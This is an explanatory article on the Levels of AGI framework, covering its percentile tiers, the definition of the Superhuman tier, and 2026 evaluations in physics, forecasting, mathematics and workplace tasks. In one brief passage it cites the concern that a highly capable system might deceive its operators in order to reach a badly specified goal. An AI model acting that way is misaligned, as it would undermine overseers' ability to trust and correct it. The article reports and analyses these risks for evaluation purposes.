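# Percentile levels of AGI and the single tier above human ability

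## What are the levels of AGI, and how is a system placed on them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a general system far above human ability. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). By 2023, some researchers considered that year's chatbots to be AGI already, while OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

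In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring AGI on a scale instead of treating it as a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in 2024) grades an AI system on how well it does a task compared with people and on how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Morris and colleagues based the scale on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels let policymakers and engineers discuss self-driving cars in common terms, and Morris and colleagues wanted a similar vocabulary for comparing AI systems, judging their risks and following progress.

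A scale can also include definitions of AGI that would otherwise compete. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 were AGI because they could be applied to so many tasks. Their description fits what the framework calls Emerging AGI, the lowest level that counts as AI. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits the next level up, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits two levels above that.

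### The ladder and its two columns

In the framework, performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The table has six levels of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks, in which it manages its own knowledge, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.

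| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work behind a software interface |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; the best language models on short essays and simple code | not yet achieved |
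| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso (renamed Exceptional in 2025) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | ASI, not yet achieved |

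A percentile is the share of a reference group that a given performance exceeds, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 people in every 100. The share of the group that can still match the system falls from one in two at the Competent threshold to one in ten at Expert and one in a hundred at Virtuoso. If a million adults have a skill, a system could reach the Virtuoso threshold and still do worse than ten thousand of them.

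Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, and some rest on loose comparisons. They put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, at Level 5 because it does that one task better than the world's top scientists. They put DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but its mistakes, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, keep it out of Level 4. Deep Blue is at Level 4, since beating the reigning world chess champion in 1997 was evidently not enough for Level 5.

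The framework defines ASI, the cell in the bottom right corner, as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. This is a lower bar than "far above human ability", since a system would meet it by slightly outperforming the best person on each task. The definition also covers tasks that people cannot do at all, where any success outperforms all humans. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals, communicating with animals, and making high-quality predictions from very large bodies of data as examples.

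### The rules of placement

For every level above Emerging, Morris and colleagues rate a system on a task by its percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. In their example, they compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Restricting the comparison to adults who have the skill makes a large difference. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults play chess, and a program beats exactly half of those players. It is at the 50th percentile among players, which makes it Competent. Measured against all 1,000 adults, it beats the 50 weaker players and the 900 who cannot play, or 95 percent, which would make it Expert. The reference group also varies between levels. Emerging refers to an unskilled human, the next three levels to skilled adults, and the top level simply to "humans".

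A narrow system's level is essentially its rating on its one task. A general system needs a single rating for many tasks, so the framework assigns it a level if it performs at least at that level on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be Expert or even Superhuman at some tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy, and so rated them Level 1 overall.

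Such uneven systems are now called jagged, meaning that they are far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. In *The Shape of AI*, on his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick traces the image to a 2023 paper he co-wrote, which described a "jagged frontier" of AI ability, where the line between easy and hard tasks does not follow human intuition. The researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of "jagged intelligence" the following year, probably under the influence of that paper, according to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to a mailing list on word origins. Google DeepMind has since adopted the word. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and metrics for describing a model's strengths and weaknesses. The 2023 AGI levels framework had already called for each model's documentation to state the mixture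 of levels the model reaches.

The framework leaves open how many tasks count as "most", and its wording suggests two different thresholds. Morris and colleagues write that a system which passes the majority of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have that level of generality. A few lines later they decline to set a percentage, mentioning 90 percent only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. They expect the right figure to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, because individual people do not perform consistently across all possible tasks either, and we still call them generally intelligent.

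There is also no benchmark, meaning no fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. Morris and colleagues did not propose one, partly because the job is complex and partly because they thought many organisations and disciplines should contribute. They say it should be a broad suite covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, with some open-ended tasks that need human judgement to score. It should also be a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. With such a benchmark, refusing a level is easier than granting one. An evaluator can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but a pass always depends on which tasks the testers thought to include.

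### A worked example

The example below uses an invented system and invented scores to show the effect of the missing percentage. A real test would need far more than ten tasks.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 (beats everyone) | Superhuman |
| Mathematics | 99.4 | Virtuoso |
| Programming | 97 | Expert |
| Translation | 96 | Expert |
| Summarising documents | 94 | Expert |
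| Legal research | 92 | Expert |
| Medical diagnosis | 91 | Expert |
| Learning a new game from its rules | 63 | Competent |
| Spatial puzzles | 55 | Competent |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 30 | Emerging |

Under a 60 percent rule, the system must reach a level on at least six of the ten tasks to be placed at that level. It is an Expert because it scores at or above the 90th percentile on seven tasks, but at or above the 99th, the threshold for Virtuoso, on only two. Under a 90 percent rule, which requires nine tasks, it is Competent because nine of its scores are at or above the 50th percentile but only seven are at or above the 90th. Under a 100 percent rule, its score of 30 on the last task would make it Emerging.

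The general procedure is to sort the scores from highest to lowest and use the one in position *p* × *n* (rounded up to a whole number), where *n* is the number of tasks and *p* is the required share. Here that is the sixth score (92) for the 60 percent rule and the ninth (55) for the 90 percent rule. Raising the scores above that position does not change the rating. If this system became unbeatable at mathematics, or improved at chess until no human could ever win a game against it, its general level would stay the same under either rule.

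The choice of tasks can matter as much as the percentage. If the list gains ten more board games, all of which the system plays better than any human, the system reaches the 99th percentile on 12 of 20 tasks. That is enough for the 60 percent rule to make it a Virtuoso, although it has gained nothing outside board games. Under the 90 percent rule it remains Competent, because it reaches the 90th percentile on 17 tasks and would need 18 to move up.

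Morris and colleagues also raise, but don't settle, the question of whether some tasks should be compulsory. They call metacognitive abilities key prerequisites for generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. If knowing when to ask for help were compulsory, the invented system would be an Emerging AGI whatever the percentage. The same ten scores can therefore place the system at three different levels, depending on decisions that the framework leaves to whoever builds the benchmark.

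### The six principles

Morris and colleagues arrived at the ladder by reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drawing six principles from them. A definition of AGI should

1. focus on capabilities, not processes;
2. take in both generality and performance;
3. require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones;
4. go by a system's potential, not by whether anyone has deployed it;
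5. use tasks that people value in real life;
6. mark out the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The first and last principles bear directly on the top tier. Because only capabilities count, a system reaches Level 5 on results alone and need not think as people do or be conscious. The same principle rules out sorting Level 5 systems by how they work. A chess program that wins by brute search and one that wins by learned judgement belong at the same level if both beat everybody.

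The principle about the path is the reason for having levels. Morris and colleagues intended each level to come with its own tests, its own risks and its own changes in how people work with AI. They associate Expert AGI with economic disruption and job displacement. They expect many of the most extreme concerns to emerge at Virtuoso AGI and ASI, for example that a system able to outperform its operators might deceive them in order to reach a badly specified goal. The framework has only one level above human ability, although the same reasoning would seem to apply there, since a system slightly better than any person may not pose the same risks as one that is better by a wide margin. The paper's title may be enough to explain this, since Morris and colleagues set out to grade the path to AGI, and most of what could be called ASI lies past the end of that path.

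The same paper has a second ladder, for autonomy, which is easy to confuse with the first. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Higher levels of capability make higher levels of autonomy possible but do not require them. A hospital could use a Level 5 system only as a consultant that answers when a doctor asks. The autonomy level therefore describes how people have chosen to use a system and does not affect its place on the performance ladder.

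### Later versions and a first attempt at measurement

In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso AGI" to "Exceptional AGI". The only reason given was that the new term better captures the level of capability. Morris and colleagues adopted the name in a revision of their own paper dated 24 September 2025. They changed nothing else of substance in the table, including the thresholds and example systems, and the text still describes the leading language models as they stood in September 2023. The words "not yet achieved" beside Competent AGI are therefore a judgement on the generation of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, not on the systems of 2025 or 2026.

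In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues prepared for Level 4 capability and deferred superintelligence to future work. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they defined superintelligence as human-like general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. But the plan still covered AI systems with superhuman concepts or capabilities that people cannot easily understand without help. They thought their oversight methods could work on a system moderately stronger than its overseer, even if those methods would fail on a superintelligence. Both kinds of system could fall in Level 5, so the company's levels do not make a distinction that its own safety researchers needed.

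Other work uses the original definition of the top tier. A paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites the framework in describing superintelligence as more capable of intellectual tasks than "100% of skilled humans".

The original framework did not include a benchmark. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and two others who co-wrote that framework, called the levels a first step and proposed a way to measure performance. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would test an AI system on tasks for each faculty, using private questions so that the answers cannot have been in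 the system's training data. They would give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles rather than a single level, so averaging does not hide a weak faculty. Burnell and colleagues think a system that scores below the median person on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. This view is closer to the 100 percent rule of the worked example than to the 60 percent rule, although it applies to ten broad faculties and not to every task within them.

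Burnell and colleagues also want a different reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly an American high-school diploma). The original framework compares a system only with people who have the skill in question. The change may matter little for a test of attention or short-term recall, which almost everyone in the sample can attempt, but it is likely to matter a lot for specialist knowledge such as law or programming, where most of the sample would be like the 900 adults who cannot play chess. A system at the 99th percentile of this sample could be well below the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and so below Level 4.

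No one can yet run the whole procedure. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other abilities are fully public, so AI systems may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues were working with academic researchers on private replacements. Until those exist, a general system's level remains an informed estimate, as it was in 2023.

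## When does an AI system count as outperforming every human?

Morris and colleagues define the Superhuman tier as "outperforms 100% of humans". To apply this definition, an evaluator has to decide which humans to compare the system with, what tools those people may use, whether the system must do better on average or every time, and whether to compare it with individuals or teams. Morris and colleagues answer these questions only in part, and a different answer can change a system's rating by several levels.

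### Four decisions behind one phrase

At the highest level, comparing a system with all skilled adults gives the same result as comparing it with everyone, because a system that beats every skilled adult also beats everyone who lacks the skill. But nobody can test everyone, so in practice "every human" means the people who entered a contest or the experts a research team managed to recruit. Most skills have no world ranking like the one in chess, where a program that beats the strongest players does not need to play the rest.

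Morris and colleagues leave open which tools people should have in the comparison and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example of self-driving cars, drivers already have driver-assistance technology, so comparing the car with a person driving without it would be a poor guide to whether the car is safe enough. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system, but those tools can't include the system being tested. Otherwise people could match the system by copying its answers, and no system could outperform a person who used it sensibly.

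A system can outperform every human on average without doing so in every case. A self-driving car, for example, could have fewer accidents per mile than any human driver and still crash in situations that an ordinary driver handles easily. Morris and colleagues thought that fully autonomous cars might belong at Level 4, but suspected that the public would not accept them as safe until they reached Level 5. They did not say whether Level 5 requires superiority on average or in every case. A percentile suggests an average, and on that reading a Superhuman system can still occasionally lose to a much weaker opponent, as the best Go programs have.

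A 2026 result shows how much the answer depends on the evaluator's standard. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The testers described this as "effectively reaching human parity". An evaluator who goes by averages could just as well call the model superhuman, while one who requires a win in every case could reject that label because of the other 4 percent.

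The words "no human can match" in the framework's definition of ASI suggest a comparison with individuals rather than teams. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, sets a much higher bar by describing superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

Deciding what counts as one AI system can be just as hard. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An evaluator could treat those agents as a single system or as a workforce larger than most university faculties, and comparing such a workforce with one mathematician seems odd.

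### AlphaFold and the pocket calculator

Whether AlphaFold belongs at Level 5 depends almost entirely on which tools the competing scientists have. Without tools, nobody can work out a protein's shape from a sequence of several hundred amino acids, so any moderately successful program would outperform every human. Scientists with computers are a more serious comparison group. Research teams have competed for decades to predict structures with their own software, and AlphaFold beat them.

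Scientists outperform AlphaFold on accuracy when they can use a laboratory. They can determine a protein's structure by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. Evaluators treat these experimental structures as the correct answers when they score AlphaFold, so it cannot outscore the experiments on accuracy. AlphaFold is far faster and cheaper, since an experiment may take months or fail altogether. The Superhuman rating is therefore reasonable for predicting a structure from its sequence by computation, but not for determining a structure by any available means.

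A calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any unaided person, which would seem to satisfy the definition of Level 5. Yet Morris and colleagues list calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", because people do not regard it as AI. Level 0 is the only level without a performance threshold. Tools affect the comparison here too, since a calculator does not outperform a person who has one, but they are not the reason for its placement.

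Excluding calculators is hard to reconcile with the principle that levels should depend on capabilities and not on processes. SHRDLU and calculators both follow hand-written rules, and a calculator is much better at its task than SHRDLU was at its own, yet only SHRDLU counts as AI, at Level 1. The exclusion is still sensible, because a scale for AI that put every spreadsheet in its top tier would be useless. But it means that outperforming every human is not enough for Level 5. Someone must first decide that the system is AI, and the framework has no test for that.

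### Skills that no human has

In the framework, any success at a task that people cannot do at all, such as communicating with animals, also counts as Superhuman. At the middle levels, an evaluator would calculate a percentile by dividing the number of skilled adults the system beats by the total number of skilled adults. If nobody has the skill, both numbers are zero and the percentile is undefined. The top level can still apply only because its definition refers to "humans" without the word "skilled". The comparison group then includes everyone, and since everyone scores zero, any success by the system outperforms them all.

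On ordinary tasks, a system has to outperform the best people to reach Level 5, but on a task no human can do, a system with any ability at all starts at Level 5. Suppose that one program correctly interprets a single whale call in a thousand, which is barely better than chance, while another can hold a conversation with a whale. Both outperform 100 percent of humans. Neither could ever have been at the Competent or Expert level, because there are no human whale-speakers to compare them with.

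Some AI systems already have abilities with no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the direct generation of images. Read literally, the definition would make even a crude lidar system Superhuman at sensing with lasers. Burnell and colleagues leave such abilities to later versions of their own scheme.

It is also hard to say which tasks are beyond all humans and which are only difficult for them, because the answer often depends on how broadly someone describes the task. Morris and colleagues give communicating with animals as an example, and shepherds already do this with their dogs, though not in the way the paper means. Another of the paper's examples is making predictions, but in 2026 the best human forecasters were still about as good as the best AI systems.

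### Weak baselines and wrong answer keys

Even after an evaluator has made all these choices, the claim that a system beats everyone is only as reliable as the data on human performance, called the human baseline. Sampling is one limit. Suppose a system beats every person in a random sample of *n* skilled adults. If a share *q* of all skilled adults were better than the system, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1 percent, that chance falls below 5 percent once the sample reaches 299 people. Beating all 299 people is therefore good evidence that a system has reached the 99th percentile, the threshold for Level 4.

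Level 5 requires *q* to be zero, and no sample can establish that. Even if a system outperforms all 1,000 people in a sample, up to about 0.3 percent of the population could still be better than it. If a million adults have the skill, that is up to about 3,000 people. Burnell and colleagues mention that evaluators could require a system to match the highest score in the human sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

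Baselines also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since then. It warned that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time and planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

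Many benchmarks have an even weaker connection to human performance. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to show progress over earlier AI systems and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular test. Hong, Burnham and Bye work at or write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and reviews other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch of reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

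Mistakes in the answer key can make an excellent system look worse than it is. If experts write 100 questions and get five of their own answers wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95, while a person who shares the experts' mistakes scores 100. As a system approaches the top of human ability, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors. This has become a practical concern in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade models' answers and found that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly exhausted some leading benchmarks.

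Weak or outdated human samples can exaggerate how many people a system beats, and faulty answer keys can make it look less capable than it is.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the question of credit

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The comparison group for this task is everyone who had tried to prove the conjecture in the previous 167 years, all of whom had failed.

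It is less clear whether Claude alone outperformed other mathematicians, or Claude and Levent Alpöge together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That describes a partnership in which the AI did more and more of the work. If the pair deserves the credit, a mathematician with a very powerful tool outperformed mathematicians without one, and the Superhuman rating belongs to the combination. Rating Claude alone would require knowing how far it gets without Alpöge and how far other mathematicians get with its help.

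Humans can claim less of the credit for other results of 2026. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, in some cases prompted by people with no formal mathematical expertise. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers, among the year's results. But credit can be disputed even when thousands of agents do the work. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

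Even if Claude deserved all the credit for solving the Riemann hypothesis, that would not put it in the Superhuman tier for mathematics as a whole. Whoever first solves an open problem has outperformed everyone else on that problem. Andrew Wiles did so in the 1990s when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which had gone unproved for more than 350 years, but nobody concluded that he was better than every other mathematician at everything. People also hear about a system's famous proof but mostly don't hear about the problems on which it made no progress.

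Rating an AI system's mathematical ability requires a set of problems fixed in advance. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model solved six of the ten problems in one such set, First Proof, in June 2026, which was short of the level of top mathematicians. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced problems with checkable answers. The two scores measure slightly different skills, since First Proof requires full proofs and FrontierMath requires answers, but it is fairly clear that AI is improving at mathematics.

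### Fifty physics problems

Chandra and colleagues ran the 2026 test that comes closest to comparing AI with the best people in an entire field. They collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists around the world, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each answer is easy to check and hard to guess. Contributors most often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and altered it so that the published answer no longer applied. One problem changes a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts able to solve it would have needed several days before modern AI agents existed.

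Five AI agents each had one attempt at each of the 50 problems, with web search and the ability to write and run programs. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3. One built on Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest solved 21. Without web search, the top two agents each solved 46. Because there were only 50 problems and a single run, Astra's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89 to almost 100 percent.

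The problem that Astra missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Its creator started from the equation and so already knew the answer. None of the other agents solved it either. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers were right, so Astra had done better on those problems than the experts who supplied them.

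This evidence is striking, but it does not come from a controlled comparison. Disagreement with Astra prompted the review, so a mistake shared by Astra and an expert could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the human baseline is not fully separate from the systems under test. No group of people took the test under the same conditions, and the figure for human performance, about a day or less for a world expert, is an estimate.

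Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents have greater breadth than any individual and that their calculations match those of world experts even within a speciality. These two findings support different levels. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so Astra is Superhuman if the task is the whole set and the comparison is with one person working without AI. If the task is calculation within a single speciality, Astra equals the leading expert but does not surpass them, which fits the Virtuoso level. Compared with the whole group of contributors, each working on their own subject, Astra has no advantage in breadth, only in speed, cost and perhaps accuracy.

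The test also covers only part of a physicist's work, because it grades final answers, which can be right even when the derivation is unsound. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The strongest models got more than 95 percent right, but models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. This flaw matters much more when the task is to produce an argument that other physicists can rely on than when someone only needs the number.

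Chandra and colleagues also think that agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. They present this as their own experience and have no measurements for it. If they are right, the same system could be Superhuman at calculation and several levels lower at research, though people outside the field might treat the two as one skill.

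### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people and machines can answer the same questions and be scored against the same outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has held regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

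Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly three points, so the data would also fit a true lead of about six points for either side.

The individual results are more useful for placing a bot on the ladder, since the framework seems to compare systems with individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best bot did better than the other six. That puts it at the 60th percentile of this small group and makes it Competent. It would surely rank much higher among all adults who make forecasts, because professional forecasters are a demanding reference group.

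An AI system might count as outperforming every human if it comes first in an open contest. The Metaculus Cup accepts both people and machines. Its leaderboard for 20 August 2026, which de Neufville (2026) reproduces in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had a bot in first place with 661 points and a human second with 621. De Neufville, who has worked with a company that makes forecasting bots, had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. AFP, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), reported that AI systems took the top two places that September, which means they outperformed 100 percent of the humans who took part.

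So AI forecasters in the same summer were either Competent or Superhuman, depending on the contest. The questions and entrants differed, and with many bots in a tournament, the luckiest has a good chance of finishing above its true rank. But much of the difference comes from which people the bots were compared with. When some of the world's best forecasters competed under controlled conditions, several of them still beat every bot, which is enough to rule out Level 5 for forecasting.

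### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job, giving AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. It judged the results by the standard it applies to its employees. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average.

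The November tests included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

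Epoch hires people for these tasks and its standard is a pass mark, not a percentile, so this result does not show that the models score below the human median. Half of all adults who can plan a research project might also fail. The result does show that some people do this work better than any of the models, which is enough to rule out Level 5. It probably rules out Virtuoso as well, unless Epoch's staff are all in the top 1 percent of people with their skills.

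The result is hard to dismiss because two of these models were at or near the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. They did extremely well on tests with clear questions and checkable answers, but fell short when they had to gather the context themselves and judge what was worth saying.

### Which levels the results support

| Task | Human comparison | Result | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
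| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | everyone who had tried since 1859 | proof by Alpöge and Claude | Superhuman on this one problem, for the pair |
| Physics calculations across all fields | any one physicist without AI | 49 of 50 correct | Superhuman |
| Physics calculations within one speciality | the leading specialists | roughly equal | Virtuoso |
| Forecasting, professional contest | ten Metaculus professionals | best bot beat six of the ten | Competent within this group |
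| Forecasting, open contest | human entrants to the Metaculus Cup | bots took the top two places | Superhuman among the entrants only |
| Research and design work at Epoch AI | the standard for Epoch's employees | no model met it on any task | below Superhuman, otherwise unknown |

Some task ratings reach the top tier. The strongest example is calculation across all of theoretical physics, where a model answered almost everything correctly and no individual could have attempted most of the problems. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is a greater achievement but weaker evidence for a rating, because it is a single problem and a mathematician helped.

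None of this makes any 2026 system an ASI in the framework's sense, because a general rating depends on performance across most cognitive tasks, and forecasters and office workers still outperform the models at some. The results are compatible with Competent AGI, since a model can fall short of professional standards and still match the median skilled adult. They are harder to reconcile with Expert AGI, at least if work like Epoch's makes up a large part of the task list.

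Better models may not end the disagreement soon. Two evaluators can accept every result in the table and still assign different general levels, because the framework does not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass. Ratings based on existing benchmarks will also tend to be higher than ratings based on the tasks in a person's working week, because tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to turn into benchmarks and are where AI systems do best.

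## Why does a percentile stop measuring once a system beats everyone?

A percentile measures the share of people a system beats, not the margin by which it beats them. Once the system beats everyone, its percentile stays at 100 however much the system improves. Better tests and larger human samples would settle many disputes about which people a system outperforms, but they would not make the top tier more informative.

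### Rank and distance

Suppose ten typists have speeds between 40 and 120 words per minute. A program that types 121 words per minute and one that types 12,000 both beat all ten, so both reach the 100th percentile. A percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every speed with its square or its logarithm would not change the percentiles.

Percentiles are useful partly because they ignore the margin by which a system beats people. Morris and colleagues needed a measure that would work for any task, and nobody knows how to convert a margin at chess into a margin at translation, but a system can be at the 90th percentile in both. Ignoring the margin does little harm in the middle of the human range, where there are people at almost every level of skill, so a system that improves slightly overtakes some of them and its percentile rises. Once a system is better than the best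 person, it has nobody left to overtake, so further improvement doesn't change its percentile.

### A skill that follows a bell curve

The standard deviation, a common unit of distance, measures how widely scores spread around their average. Human height and many other traits roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. On such a curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and extreme scores are very rare.

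If a skill is normally distributed, the 50th percentile is at the average, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. These are the thresholds for Competent, Expert and Virtuoso, so the human levels are fairly evenly spaced. The best person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and the best person in the world, roughly one in eight billion, is about 6.3 above it.

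Three systems at 7, 10 and 50 standard deviations above the human average would all score 100. The gap between the last two doesn't affect their rating, even though it is more than six times the gap between an average person and the best of eight billion. Yet two systems at 2.32 and 2.34, on either side of the 99th percentile, would get different levels, although hardly anyone could tell them apart.

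Virtuoso, the highest human level, is coarse too. In a group of a million, the 10,000 people above the 99th percentile range from 2.33 to about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. A system that has only just reached Virtuoso is therefore about as far below the best person as it is above the median one.

Finer divisions can fix this part of the problem. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, replace percentiles with levels based on rarity. They estimate the share *p* of the world's population that could answer a question correctly and set the question's level at −log(*p*), calibrating the base of the logarithm separately for each ability. In base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in a million can answer is at level 6. Since nobody can test the whole world,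 they use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took existing tests.

This scale separates the 10,000 people whom the framework groups together, but in base 10 it ends just below level 10, where only one person in eight billion can answer a question. If nobody can answer it, *p* is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

An evaluator could extend percentiles beyond the best human by reading them off the bell curve instead of counting people. A system at 7 standard deviations above the mean would then outperform all but one person in 780 billion, which is far more people than exist. This figure only restates the distance of 7 standard deviations, and it is right only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the range that anyone can check.

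### A skill with a heavy tail

In some skills, the best people may be much further ahead than a bell curve predicts. A standard model for this is the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe wealth. In the version below, the lowest possible score is 1 and the share of people who score above *x* is 1/*x*². Statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed because extreme scores are much more common than under a bell curve.

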